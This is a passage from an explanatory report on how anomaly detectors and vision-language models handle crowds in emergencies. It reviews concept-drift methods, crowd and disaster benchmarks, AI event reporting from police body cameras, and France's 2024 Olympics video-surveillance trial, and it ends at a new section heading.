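*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) describes AnDri, a system that stores several normal patterns and compares new data only with those that have occurred often enough recently to count as "active". When no stored pattern fits, it looks for a new one in the recent data and adds it if enough similar stretches have occurred close together.

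This suits highway traffic, where a holiday may resemble a weekend more than a weekday. On hourly traffic records from California, AnDri scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next-best real-time method scored 0.75. Across four collections, Park and colleagues report that AnDri lowered the false positive rate during transitions by 76% on average, with a detection rate similar to that of SAND, an earlier adaptive method.

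Those results are good by the field's standards, but they would still mean many false alarms. AnDri's best F1 score on the traffic data was 0.38 out of 1. At that score, if it caught half of the anomalies, about three in ten of its alarms would be correct.

AnDri also can't recognise a new pattern the first time it occurs. In one of the paper's examples, the first stretch of a new normal pattern gets a high anomaly score because the pattern is not yet active. Park and colleagues call this inherent to real-time processing. Waiting for one more stretch before reporting removes the false alarm in their example.

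A short delay does little harm when the data are hourly traffic counts. But in the Station nightclub fire, a detector that waited two minutes to confirm a change would have reported it only after people had blocked the exit.

### How a detector could learn to ignore a crush

If a detector learned faster, its false alarms would end sooner, but it would also risk missing real anomalies, which is more dangerous. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for tables of data such as financial or medical records. A detector that never changes will flag new but normal cases, while one that learns from all its data will also learn from the anomalies, until it can no longer tell them apart from normal cases.

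The walking-speed example, extended with more invented numbers, shows what this could mean for a crowd. Suppose the detector flags unusually slow movement as well as fast, and monitors a passage where people normally keep walking. During the evacuation, a queue forms and shuffles forward at a mean speed of 0.3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s. The detector raises alarms, then retrains on the last few minutes and accepts the queue as normal.

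The queue then turns into a crush, and people can move at only 0.1 m/s. Under the original baseline, this speed is six standard deviations below average and would raise an alarm, but under the new one it is only 1.3 below, well within the normal range. The change that stopped false alarms about the queue also makes the detector miss a crush that could kill people.

Huang and colleagues try to avoid this by learning selectively. Their method uses the existing detector to pick out the new cases that are most clearly normal or most clearly anomalous, then updates the detector to fit the normal cases better and keep the anomalous ones at a distance. They report the best overall results on 15 datasets in which they had created the shifts artificially.

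Selective learning should work when the old detector still ranks most cases correctly. On the concourse, the old detector would rank the runners as the most anomalous people. The update would then probably make it rate the harmless runners as even more anomalous and treat anyone who walked, including an attacker, as an example of normal behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that detectors that constantly update perform worse than frozen ones even without a disaster. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 detectors frozen after training with 10 that kept updating, using 180 sets of real measurements from fields such as industry, medicine and finance. The frozen detectors scored 64% higher on average, and still 47% higher when the researchers halved the training data.

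Frozen detectors can still lose accuracy when conditions change. On the sets with clear drift, most of them lost more accuracy than most of the updating detectors. When conditions changed abruptly, which is the closest match to a disaster, the best detectors of each kind performed about equally well, so the frozen detectors no longer had an advantage.

Parrino and colleagues think the updating detectors did badly mainly because they are designed to find isolated unusual points, so they miss collective anomalies. On data that contained only isolated anomalies, the best detectors of each kind did not differ significantly. A crush is a collective anomaly, so a detector that kept learning throughout an evacuation might be especially bad at finding one.

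### Suspending alarms and retraining

Witulska and colleagues suggest a more cautious procedure for machines. When a separate monitor finds that operating conditions have changed, the system suspends its decisions about anomalies, retrains on data from the new conditions, and resumes. This is sensible for a compressor whose load has changed. In a station, the same procedure would switch off the alarms just after the explosion, when staff might most need to know about a blocked exit.

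The monitor has to be reliable too, because a false alarm would suspend the detector for no reason. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with census-type records in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, a test widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days when it had 200. Another standard test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, raised false alarms on an average of 0.4 days even with 50 records a day, and it detected large changes well.

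Singh concludes that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms but usually miss some real changes. The reduction in false alarms is doubtful, because the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without the stricter thresholds.

Detecting that conditions have changed may be the easiest part of the problem in a disaster. An explosion that makes dozens of people run is a much bigger change than those in Singh's simulations, and a fire alarm could signal that change directly.

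Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle either. Training PeriodicCALM took about 7 seconds on 100 readings and 70 seconds on 2,000, although a video model would take longer. The detector would lack data that represent the new conditions. People might mostly run in the first few minutes of an evacuation and queue in the next few, and half an hour later relatives might be arriving. A detector trained on any one of these stages would be out of date by the next. The training data would also include any attackers present, and nobody would have had time to label them.

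Footage from earlier disasters would help a little, but emergencies vary too much for data from one to replace data from another. Running was much more common in the evacuation videos with a perceivable threat than in those without one, so a detector trained on one group would start with a wrong estimate of how common running is in the other.

Simulated emergencies are a more promising source, since CC-CLIP was trained entirely on synthetic images and still worked on real photographs. But whoever builds the simulation has to decide how many people run, how many stop to help and how attackers move. Field studies and camera footage could inform the first two choices, but they contain very little about how attackers move. If the designer assumes that attackers are the people who behave strangely, the detector will learn the same mistake from synthetic data.

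## What benchmark tests of crowd detectors measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test data with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare systems. Like a simulation, it depends on someone's decisions about how crowds behave. Whoever writes the answers decides whether a running crowd is normal, abnormal, in danger or dangerous. A detector scores well if its output matches those answers, even if the answers make little sense in a disaster.

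### Eleven clips of people scattering

A commonly used crowd benchmark from the University of Minnesota has eleven clips from three locations. In each clip, people move about calmly until they suddenly scatter near the end. *Detecting Events in Crowds Through Changes in Geometrical Dimensions of Pedestrians* (da Silva, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the people are acting rather than fleeing a real danger. The labels mark frames as normal until the scatter begins and as abnormal from then on.

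In *Holistic Features for Real-Time Crowd Behaviour Anomaly Detection* (2016), Marsden, McGuinness and colleagues trained a detector on the first 200 frames of each clip and tested it on the rest. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. Their detector got 0.929, and three existing methods got between 0.97 and 0.995.

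These excellent scores measure how well systems detect that people have started to run, which is easy in this footage. A system that measured only speed could probably do well. In one clip with 16 people, da Silva and colleagues found that average speed rose by about 1 m/s when the crowd scattered, and that the average distance between people grew from 1.47 to about 1.95 metres within 70 frames.

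In every abnormal event in the clips, a crowd starts running, so the clips can't show whether a detector recognises danger. None of them shows people running for an ordinary reason, such as to catch a train, or walking out during an emergency, although in many real evacuations nobody runs.

As a test of threat classification, the benchmark is even less informative, because everyone in the footage is harmless.

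The test is also easier than monitoring a real station, because the detector trains on footage of the same people, in the same place and light, shortly before they run. When Marsden and colleagues trained it on footage from the other two locations instead, its AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.869. They describe the dataset as quite limited in size and variation, though useful during development.

Two of the software's design choices suit these clips but could fail badly in a disaster. It discards points that barely move, treating them as noise, and it classifies a frame as normal if it is tracking fewer than ten points. The software could therefore ignore people stuck in a blocked exit, and it would classify a concourse that everyone had just fled as normal.

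The same detector did much worse at recognising violence. Marsden and colleagues also tested its four measures (how much people move in unison, how much neighbours' movements conflict, how dense the crowd is and how fast it moves on average) on 246 clips of violent and non-violent crowds. A version trained on both kinds classified 85.5% of clips correctly. A version trained only on non-violent clips, as an anomaly detector normally would be, classified 65.8% correctly, while guessing would get about half right.

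Speed contributed least to recognising violence. Removing it from the better version lowered the score by about 4 percentage points, while removing density lowered it by 22. Da Silva and colleagues likewise concluded that a crowd dispersing is easier to recognise than a fight. Their software also estimates emotions from how people move. Its estimates of fear rose for two actors who scattered, but its emotion estimates changed little for an actor whom four others attacked and tackled to the ground.

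### From simulated panic to the social-force method

One early approach to these clips came from physics. In 2000, Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek published a simulation of what they called "escape panic". Each simulated person accelerates toward a preferred velocity *v*⁰ at a rate of (*v*⁰ − *v*)/τ, where *v* is the person's actual velocity and τ is the time needed to adjust. Other forces push people away from walls and from one another. The simulation represented panic partly by raising the preferred speed, which could make people jam at the exit and take longer to get out.

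In 2009, Ramin Mehran, Alexis Oyama and Mubarak Shah adapted this model to video and called the result the social-force method. A camera can't record how fast people want to go, so the method compares the movement at each point in the picture with the average movement around it. It treats the difference as a force, learns the usual pattern of forces from normal footage and flags departures from it. Marsden and colleagues list its AUC on the Minnesota clips as 0.97 and its speed as three frames a second.

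The word "force" means something different in a simulation than it does on video. The programmer of a simulation knows what each person is trying to do because the programmer chose it. On video, a mismatch between intended and actual movement could come from fear, a shove or children playing tag. The Minnesota clips are also a poor test of the original idea because the simulated crowd gets into trouble by jamming at a door, whereas the actors in the clips spread out.

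The method is now mainly of historical interest. Newer detectors often use neural networks or vision-language models, but some of their benchmarks still have a category called "panic".

### What counts as abnormal

Many benchmarks test for a mix of accidents, crimes and behaviour that is neither. *Detecting Anomalies from Video-Sequences* (Orrù, Ghiani and colleagues, 2020) used 31 videos with five labels: panic, fight, congestion, obstacle and neutral. The paper's detector counts the groups of people in view and raises an alarm when the number changes abruptly.

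In one video, a protest march crosses the scene, which Orrù and colleagues count as an anomaly. The marchers moved slowly and stayed together, so the number of groups barely changed, and only one of the four ways of counting groups led to an alarm. The other three were scored as having made an error, although the march was orderly. In another video, which contained no anomaly, a sparse crowd set off many false alarms.

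Orrù and colleagues hope that automatic anomaly searches will help the police, so it matters that a march and a fight fall into the same category. Asif also groups very different things, listing panic and crushes alongside looting and "mob mentality". Mob mentality is a theory about why crowds behave badly, so a camera cannot record it.

Recent tests have similar lists. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos with 13 kinds of abnormal event. *CUEBENCH* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines 32 kinds of event, 18 of which are always abnormal. The table sorts the labels by what they would mean to an operator. The sorting is an interpretation, and the last row gives only examples.

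| Source of the list | Danger, perhaps with no culprit | Violence or crime | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrù and colleagues | Panic, congestion | Fights | Obstacles, a protest march |
| Asif | Panic, stampedes, trampling, crushes | Weapons, fights, violence, looting | "Mob mentality" |
| UCF-Crime | Explosions, road accidents | Abuse, arson, assault, burglary, fighting, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing, vandalism | Arrests |
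| CueBench | Explosions, panic, falls | Brawls, theft, vandalism | Jumping a queue |

The benchmarks do record the separate labels, but a score for "normal or abnormal" ignores them.

Crowd researchers reserve the word "panic" for fleeing without regard for reason or other people, and they object to its use as a label for any sudden running. A clip of people running doesn't show that they have stopped caring about one another, so it doesn't justify the label.

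Labelling a crowd "panicking" can affect the operator, who may expect people to ignore instructions or turn violent. "Sudden running" would be a more accurate label and just as easy to program. A developer could fairly reply that a safety alarm only has to detect sudden flight and that the category's name makes no difference to the software, but this doesn't justify putting running in the same category as looting.

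### Tests of context

Yu and colleagues designed CueBench to test whether models use context. Its 2,950 YouTube videos have labels that combine an event, a scene and relevant details. For example, using a zebra crossing on a green light is normal, while jaywalking is abnormal. Fourteen kinds of event can be normal or abnormal depending on context. This is real progress, because only one of the 15 earlier datasets in their comparison has any such events, and it has just four.

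The other 18 kinds of event, including panic, are "absolute" anomalies, which are abnormal in any scene. In one annotated video, an explosion and the panic are both labelled absolute. This labelling suits a test of whether something is wrong, but it gives a model no credit for recognising that running is a normal response to an explosion. CueBench does divide anomalies into three categories (safety, laws and rules, and life and health), which could help to separate dangers from offences.

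Yu and colleagues tested ten existing vision-language models and one they had trained, Cue-R1. In one task, each model had to mark when anything abnormal was happening. The score measures how well the model's time intervals overlap with the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match. Cue-R1 scored 35, and the best of the existing models scored 23.

Another task was to name the event, scene and details of each anomaly. One score measures how close the answer is to the correct entry in CueBench's classification of events. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, scored about 3 out of 100, and Cue-R1 scored 8 or 14, depending on the form of the question.

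The scoring formula makes these results look worse than they are. As printed, it divides by the product of the number of answers the model gave and the number of correct answers, so a perfect description of a video with two anomalies would score only 50. The models are also old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In one published example, a model described a video as "a peaceful protest or demonstration", although the labels included vandalism. Both could be right, since most people at a protest may be peaceful while a few break windows. A single judgment of the whole scene can't express that, and it would be just as unhelpful for a crowd of hundreds fleeing from one attacker.

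Kim and colleagues, in work from July 2026, use context differently. Their method judges the same video three times:

1. A vision-language model describes the place and what typically happens there, then judges the video against that description.
2. The model judges a version of the video in which software has drawn coloured boxes around people and objects and tracked them.
3. A language model judges a written summary of how events unfold.

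Combining the three scores gave an AUC of 92.9 out of 100 on UCF-Crime, compared with 88.4 for a single judgement of the whole video. On a second benchmark, UBnormal, the best version scored 72, compared with 59 for a single judgement of the same number of frames. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was not specially trained for either test, so the improvement came from how Kim and colleagues presented the video to it.

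The description of the place prevented at least one false alarm. In a single judgement, the model had called a video of a car park abnormal because of a sudden increase in brightness. Given a description of a typical car park at night, it correctly called the video normal. But the same step could do harm after an explosion in a station, because the model would compare the evacuation with a typical day there, which would make it look even more abnormal.

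The summary of events in a subway video included a fight, a person running and others helping someone who had fallen. The method correctly classified the video as abnormal, since there was a fight. But its evidence for that classification also included the helpers, and the example doesn't show how the model would have classified the running and helping alone.

Kim and colleagues also report yes-or-no decisions. When they flagged a video if any of the three judgements was "abnormal", the method caught 69% of the abnormal videos in UCF-Crime, with a precision of 93%. That precision depends on the test set's unusually high share of abnormal videos, 140 of 290. The figures imply about 7 false alarms among the 150 normal videos, a false positive rate of nearly 5%. If only one video in 1,000 were abnormal, roughly one alarm in 70 would be correct at the same rates. This estimate doesn't account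 for how a disaster changes the behavior of harmless people.

### Photographs of disasters

Two benchmarks use pictures of real disasters. One, *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026), pairs 1,395 photographs with 4,405 questions written with the help of a language model. The questions cover topics such as damage, blocked roads and people at risk. Of the seven models tested, GPT-4.1-mini did best, answering 91% of yes-or-no questions and 83% of open-ended ones correctly.

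The models were weaker at counting, averaging about 58% on open-ended questions about exposed people and property. A system that can't count the people in a crowd can't estimate what share of them are running.

Some errors were false alarms. Two models described a fire dancer as "on fire", and another described a calm flooded forest as the aftermath of a wildfire. Al-Mohannadi and colleagues included harmless scenes that resemble disasters, such as fireworks, to test for this kind of mistake. GPT-4.1-mini answered every yes-or-no question about them correctly. But the whole set has only 12 such pictures and 21 questions, and even a perfect score on all 21 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

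*DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1.24 million images from Twitter. GPT-5 wrote the captions, labels and questions, with instructions to describe only visible evidence and avoid unsupported assumptions about causes, identities or intent. About 98% of the images come with a note of what remains uncertain, such as whether heavy machinery is there for demolition or to clear debris. Many questions are about things absent from the image, which tests whether a model will report a fire or an ambulance that isn't there.

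GPT-5 named the right type of incident for 78.9% of the test images. A much smaller model that Diba and colleagues had trained on their data reached 81.5%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 and the trained models all scored around 78%.

GPT-5's results are hard to interpret because it also wrote most of the reference answers, so the test partly measures how closely its answers match others it wrote. Another model audited the reference answers. People then checked a sample of 1,500 images and found that about 1% of the incident labels and 2% of the answers to questions needed small changes. These answers seem mostly accurate, but GPT-5 and models trained on its output may still score higher because their wording resembles that of the reference answers.

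Both benchmarks suggest that vision-language models can often recognise a disaster, which would help an operator interpret a running crowd. But a still photograph doesn't show how fast people are moving or whether they have just turned back, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish hostile people from harmless ones. The instruction to avoid guessing at intent is sensible for describing disasters, but a threat classifier would have to judge intent.

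### From describing events to calling the police

In 2024, Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on videos from Amazon Ring home-security cameras. They found a mismatch between whether the models recommended calling the police and whether a crime was present. The racial make-up of the neighbourhood also influenced the recommendations. Those models are long out of date, so the study is more useful as a guide to what to test than as evidence about current systems.

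Newer work has examined the more basic question of whether the events a model reports took place at all. In *From Weapons to Events* (November 2026), Mustafa and Husain tested AI systems on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Each system listed what happened and when, using 16 types of event such as handcuffing and Taser use.

Another AI model then checked whether the recordings supported each reported event. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 96 of 100 sampled events. In the table, F1 again combines precision and detection rate, and the last column covers recordings in which shouting or crowd noise dominated.

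| System | F1 overall | Reported events without support | F1 with shouting or crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 63.1 | 13.6% | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 38.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 37.8 |

Even with the best system, about one in seven reported events was unsupported or only partly supported by the recording. The systems also attributed between 28% and 48% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. In an emergency, a similar mistake could lead a system to report a bystander's warning about a knife as a threat.

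All four systems did worse on the noisy recordings, which most resemble a disaster. There were only three noisy recordings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Mustafa and Husain don't report whether unsupported events became more common in noise, so the lower scores could come mainly from missed events.

The recordings show police encounters, many of them high-profile, so the error rates may not apply to station cameras in a disaster. The study also didn't test whether the systems would recommend a sensible response. Mustafa and Husain propose that a person check every reported event against the footage before using it. Such checking is reasonable for a case file but would be much harder in a control room during an emergency.

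### A test with harmless runners

None of these tests measures how well a system separates harmless from hostile people during the same emergency. The Minnesota dataset labels all fleeing as abnormal, and CueBench labels panic as abnormal in every context. A benchmark can penalize a detector for flagging an evacuation or a rescue only if it labels some evacuations and rescues as benign. Another dataset may do this, but high scores on the ones described here are not evidence that a detector could pass such a test.

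CueBench's format could label "running" in a "station" with a "fire alarm" as normal, just as crossing on a green light is normal. Researchers could start from the evacuation videos that van der Wal and colleagues coded and the false-alarm clips that Barr and colleagues coded, but someone would still have to label individual people.

With those labels, researchers could estimate how often a detector wrongly flags people in crisis conditions. Estimating the detection rate would be much harder because it requires recordings of many different attackers among fleeing crowds, and the Leytonstone footage shows only one attacker.

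## What evaluations of deployed crowd surveillance found

In 2024, France tested crowd-surveillance software on about 800 working cameras before, during and after the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games. Unlike a benchmark, the trial had real crowds, heavy rain and staff who had to decide how to respond to each alarm, so it also produced counts of how many alarms were useful.

The official evaluation is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, academics and lawyers, as well as the police and transport bodies that had used the software. Those bodies also supplied the figures. They wanted to keep the software and had little reason to make it look worse than it was, so the unflattering figures are probably more trustworthy.

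### Eight kinds of event

A law of May 2023 allowed the trial only at large sporting, recreational or cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and on the transport serving them. It banned facial recognition. A Senate report by Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, lists the eight kinds of event that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
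- the presence or use of weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- fires starting

Of the things the software detected, only a weapon comes close to indicating hostility, and most people carrying guns at a big public event in France are police officers or soldiers. The software was therefore not a threat classifier. The vendors had trained it on examples of each thing it was meant to detect instead of letting it learn what was normal at each site, so it was not quite an anomaly detector either. But it shared the anomaly detector's main weakness, because staff still had to set thresholds by watching ordinary crowds.

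Four operators took part. The Paris police, the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris transport operator (RATP) used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used a rival product from Videtics. The SNCF wanted help because it has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen people to watch them.

### Calibration and the human check

Before each deployment, staff chose which events each camera should look for and marked the parts of the picture where those events mattered. For crowding, they set a threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. They then ran the software on live video without acting on its alarms, and adjusted the settings. An official from the interior ministry had to supervise.

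The zones were hard to draw because, on a flat picture, the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track. As a result, the software reported people on the rails who were safely on the platform. With practice, the share of the SNCF's alarms that were false fell from about two-thirds during calibration before the Games (437 of 662) to a little over 40% in operational use.

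Each alarm showed the operator which camera had raised it, when, and for what kind of event. It did not mark the person or object responsible, so the operator had to search the picture and often check neighbouring cameras. At the RATP, staff in a separate room checked each alarm first and called the security control room if they thought it might be real. The control room then decided whether to send anyone. The law also barred operators from basing a decision about an individual, or a prosecution, on an alarm alone.

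The RATP would have liked the software to highlight what had triggered an alarm, but the SNCF preferred staff to judge the image without a hint. Both positions are reasonable for a single alarm, but with dozens at once, the SNCF's approach would take time that staff might not have.

### Almost no alarms for crowd movement

Crowd movement is the event most like the forty people running across the station concourse. The trial produced very little evidence about it because operators often chose settings that minimized alarms.

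The RATP had received one crowd-movement alarm at a Taylor Swift concert, but it got none during the Olympics because it set the speed threshold so high. The SNCF had set 100 camera analyses to look for crowd movements but counted no detections during the Olympics. It told the committee of two detections, which probably came at other events. The Paris police recorded two during the Paralympics and classed neither as false. Cannes had none during its film festival.

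Operators gave little feedback, and it was discouraging. The software could mistake groups walking calmly in the same direction, such as passengers getting off a train, for a rush. Raising the threshold avoids this error, but nobody knows whether the software would still have detected a crowd that was really fleeing. The RATP had wanted direct access to Wintics so that it could simulate crowd movements, but the ministry controlled the contract.

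The Comité d'évaluation first lists crowd movement among the uses with broadly satisfactory performance, but two pages later calls the results uncertain and in need of improvement. Politicians repeated both assessments. Dumont and de La Gontrie list crowd movement as uncertain, while Riotton (2025), in *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, a report for the National Assembly, lists it as satisfactory. "Uncertain" is the better description, since there were too few detections to judge performance either way.

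### Correct alarms that help nobody

The SNCF's figures for abandoned objects during the Olympics are much more informative. The software raised 270 alarms, and 168 (62%) were false. It mistook station furniture for abandoned objects 94 times, and puddles, reflections or patches of light 35 times. The other 102 alarms were technically correct, but 81 were for cleaning equipment. That left 21 useful alarms, or about 8% of the total.

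The committee's 62% figure for "false positives" is the share of alarms that were false, so it corresponds to a precision of 38%, not a false positive rate of 62%.

The committee distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A technical false alarm is a mistake by the software, such as taking a puddle for a suitcase. An operational false alarm occurs when the software works as staff set it up to, but flags an event of no interest, such as an authorised worker on the tracks. Some cases are hard to classify. If a suitcase appears unattended because its owner is just outside the frame, the software has arguably worked properly, and a quick check does no harm.

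Better software can reduce technical false alarms, but operational ones are harder to reduce because avoiding them requires knowing who or what is supposed to be there. Neither term covers the mistake that matters most for a threat classifier, which is to detect running correctly but classify the runners as attackers.

The table compares the SNCF's figures with those of the RATP, also for the Olympics.

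| Operator and event | Alarms | Technically correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1%) |
| RATP, people in forbidden areas | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, crowding | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The two operators meant different things by "useful". The SNCF counted any object that could be dangerous or whose contents staff couldn't see, such as a closed bag. The RATP's figures add up to 14, the number of alarms its staff passed on to the security control room. The eightfold difference in the table is therefore not a like-for-like comparison.

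Nearly nine in ten crowding alarms were technically correct, but only one in 346 was useful. Dense crowds are normal after an Olympic event, and the stations already had so many staff that they seldom needed an automated alert to notice one.

The software sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. In the hours after a disaster, a station could be full of people sitting on the floor.

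### Why nobody knows how many events the software missed

Operators see the software's false alarms, but they learn of a missed event only if someone notices it. Measuring the detection rate would have required people to watch the same video and compare what they saw with what the software reported. The committee repeatedly asked for this on at least a sample of footage, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally.

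The SNCF searched its incident reports for events the software should have caught and found none. This is weak evidence, because an incident that staff also missed would not be in the reports. The SNCF did find that none of the cameras it had set up to detect crowding was pointing at the crowd difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024.

At the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in a forbidden area during a visit by the committee. The committee asked whether any other patrols had gone there undetected. The police had not checked, but did so on request and found no others, so the software had missed none in this very small test.

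The committee would have liked staff to test the software by leaving bags unattended, walking into forbidden areas or simulating a fire. Such tests are cheap, and without them a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing happened or that the software failed.

### Rain, puddles and new benches

Calibration before the Games took place in good weather, but heavy rain followed. Some cameras produced such poor results that staff temporarily switched them off. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and furniture that the SNCF had added for the Games set off false alarms for abandoned objects. At Vaires-sur-Marne, animals, insects and branches moving in the wind set off intruder alarms. The software also worked less well at night, and a camera that someone had knocked out of position needed new detection zones.

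These are everyday examples of distribution shift. An explosion in a station would cause a much larger shift, because smoke, dust, debris and failed lighting would all change the image at once, with no time to recalibrate.

The fire and fall alerts, which might help most in a disaster, performed worst. The software confused flames with car lights, illuminated signs, fountains at sunrise and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. It struggled to distinguish people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person. The Paris police gave up on the fall alert before using it operationally, because it reacted to any object of about the right size. An alert for a person on the floor might have helped at Leytonstone, but only if it had worked better than these did.

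Crowding alerts did better overall. During the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 42 false alarms among 401 alerts. However, two weaknesses would matter in a crush. The software sometimes had trouble counting people who stood very close together, and the police warned that a distant camera might fail to detect movement in a very dense crowd.

### How many alarms people can check

Cannes had the worst results. During its film festival in May 2024, the software raised 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock. One municipal police officer was on duty per shift. Nearly a third of the alarms went unprocessed, and none of the 25,639 that officers processed required sending anyone to the scene.

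Outstretched arms and people scratching their noses triggered the gun alert, which also missed some police officers' guns. Before the Christmas market, staff raised the alert thresholds and chose better camera positions. The software then detected soldiers' weapons, which the city considered an improvement. An alert also led officers to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall.

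Other operators received fewer alarms. The SNCF received about 28 a day across the whole trial, and the RATP about 104 a day during the Olympics. TfL's trial at Willesden Green averaged 55 alerts a day, though that average doesn't show how many were correct.

According to a French interior ministry note in the committee's annex, TfL originally aimed to reduce fare evasion. The note also says that police officers showed the cameras weapons outside opening hours so that the software could learn to recognise them. This gave the system examples it would never otherwise have had, but a weapon displayed in an empty station is far easier to spot than one held by someone in a fleeing crowd.

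The annex also covers weapon scanners from the American company Evolv, which New York tried out in its subway in 2024. It reports 85% "false negatives" and says they slowed passengers down. A missed weapon doesn't slow anyone down, so the figure probably refers to false alarms. It is also unclear whether 85% is a share of alarms or of passengers, which would be very different results. The annex quotes a description of Brussels police receiving too many alarms to act on each one, alongside press reports of falling theft and time saved elsewhere in Belgium.

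### What an evacuation would have set off

The committee describes no real or staged mass evacuation or attack at the monitored sites, so the trial can't provide a false positive rate for crisis conditions or a detection rate for attackers under any conditions. But the errors staff recorded on ordinary days suggest which alarms would become more frequent in a crisis.

In a disaster, the most common alarms would probably be for people in forbidden areas, as they were at both transport operators. Many of the people detected were authorized to be there. The SNCF's detections included maintenance workers, and everyone the software found in the wrong place at the Cannes festival was a security guard. After an explosion, paramedics, firefighters and volunteers would enter the same areas in much larger numbers. Passengers fleeing along the tracks would also set off alarms, and those alarms would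 be both technically correct and urgent.

People often leave their bags behind when they run, so each bag could raise a correct alarm for an abandoned object. Some of those alarms would be worth checking because there could be a second bomb, but the software could not identify which ones. It might also mistake ambulances with flashing lights for fires.

The RATP's software waited at least 30 seconds before repeating an alarm for the same event in the same zone of the same camera. With 300 cameras and only one active zone on each, that still allows up to 600 alarms a minute. A real emergency would probably not trigger every camera, but even a twentieth of that rate, 30 a minute, would be far too much for people used to about 100 a day. The human check that makes the system acceptable in normal use would then fail when the alarms were hardest to interpret.

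### A trial that everyone reads differently

The operators wanted to continue. The RATP credits the software with 62 operational interventions, but according to the committee, staff passed 62 cases to the control room for further checks, and a few of those led to someone going to the scene. The SNCF counted seven interventions, six for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object. One of the six was for a person climbing under a train on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, so even a few useful alarms can be worth having.

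The SNCF also argues that the Games were a poor test because stations were full of police and security staff, who would have noticed most problems anyway. This is fair, and the committee agrees, but it only explains why the software had little to add. It doesn't show that the software would do well with fewer staff. One Paris police officer told the committee that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present".

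Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software or dropping it, and recommended a longer trial. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, objects to this reasoning in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, an article for the magazine of the Human Rights League (LDH). Dumortier writes that the cameras did not contribute significantly to security at the Games, and that the authorities then used the lack of convincing results as grounds for an extension.

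Weak evidence is a good reason to collect more, but a trial isn't much of a test if its supporters can extend it whatever the result. Setting a required detection rate and precision beforehand would solve this problem, but nobody did that for crowd movement.

Civil-liberties groups raised objections that better performance would not resolve. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing a technology that would lead to facial recognition. The LDH feared that operators would follow the system's prompts instead of looking for danger themselves. The committee found no breach of fundamental rights in the trial, but it also warned that the public could get used to such surveillance.

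The legal basis for the trial lapsed on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it until March 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the bill that contained it. The Council did not rule on the surveillance itself. The government then put a renewal until 31 December 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the renewal, but the committee rejected it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent complained that private companies write the algorithms without real public control and that some towns were already using them illegally.

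Deputies adopted the final text of the *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) on 3 February 2026, and senators adopted the Sénat's version (2026) two days later. An amendment to a later bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, would change the year 2027 to 2030. This suggests that the renewal became law and that, as of late 2026, operators may run the software at major events until the end of 2027.

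Riotton proposed testing automated crowd surveillance at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 and the cycling world championships in 2027. A large evacuation drill, with volunteers running, waiting, turning back and helping one another, would be a better test of how it performs in a crisis.

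## Recorded cases of crisis behaviour flagged as attack, spam or fraud

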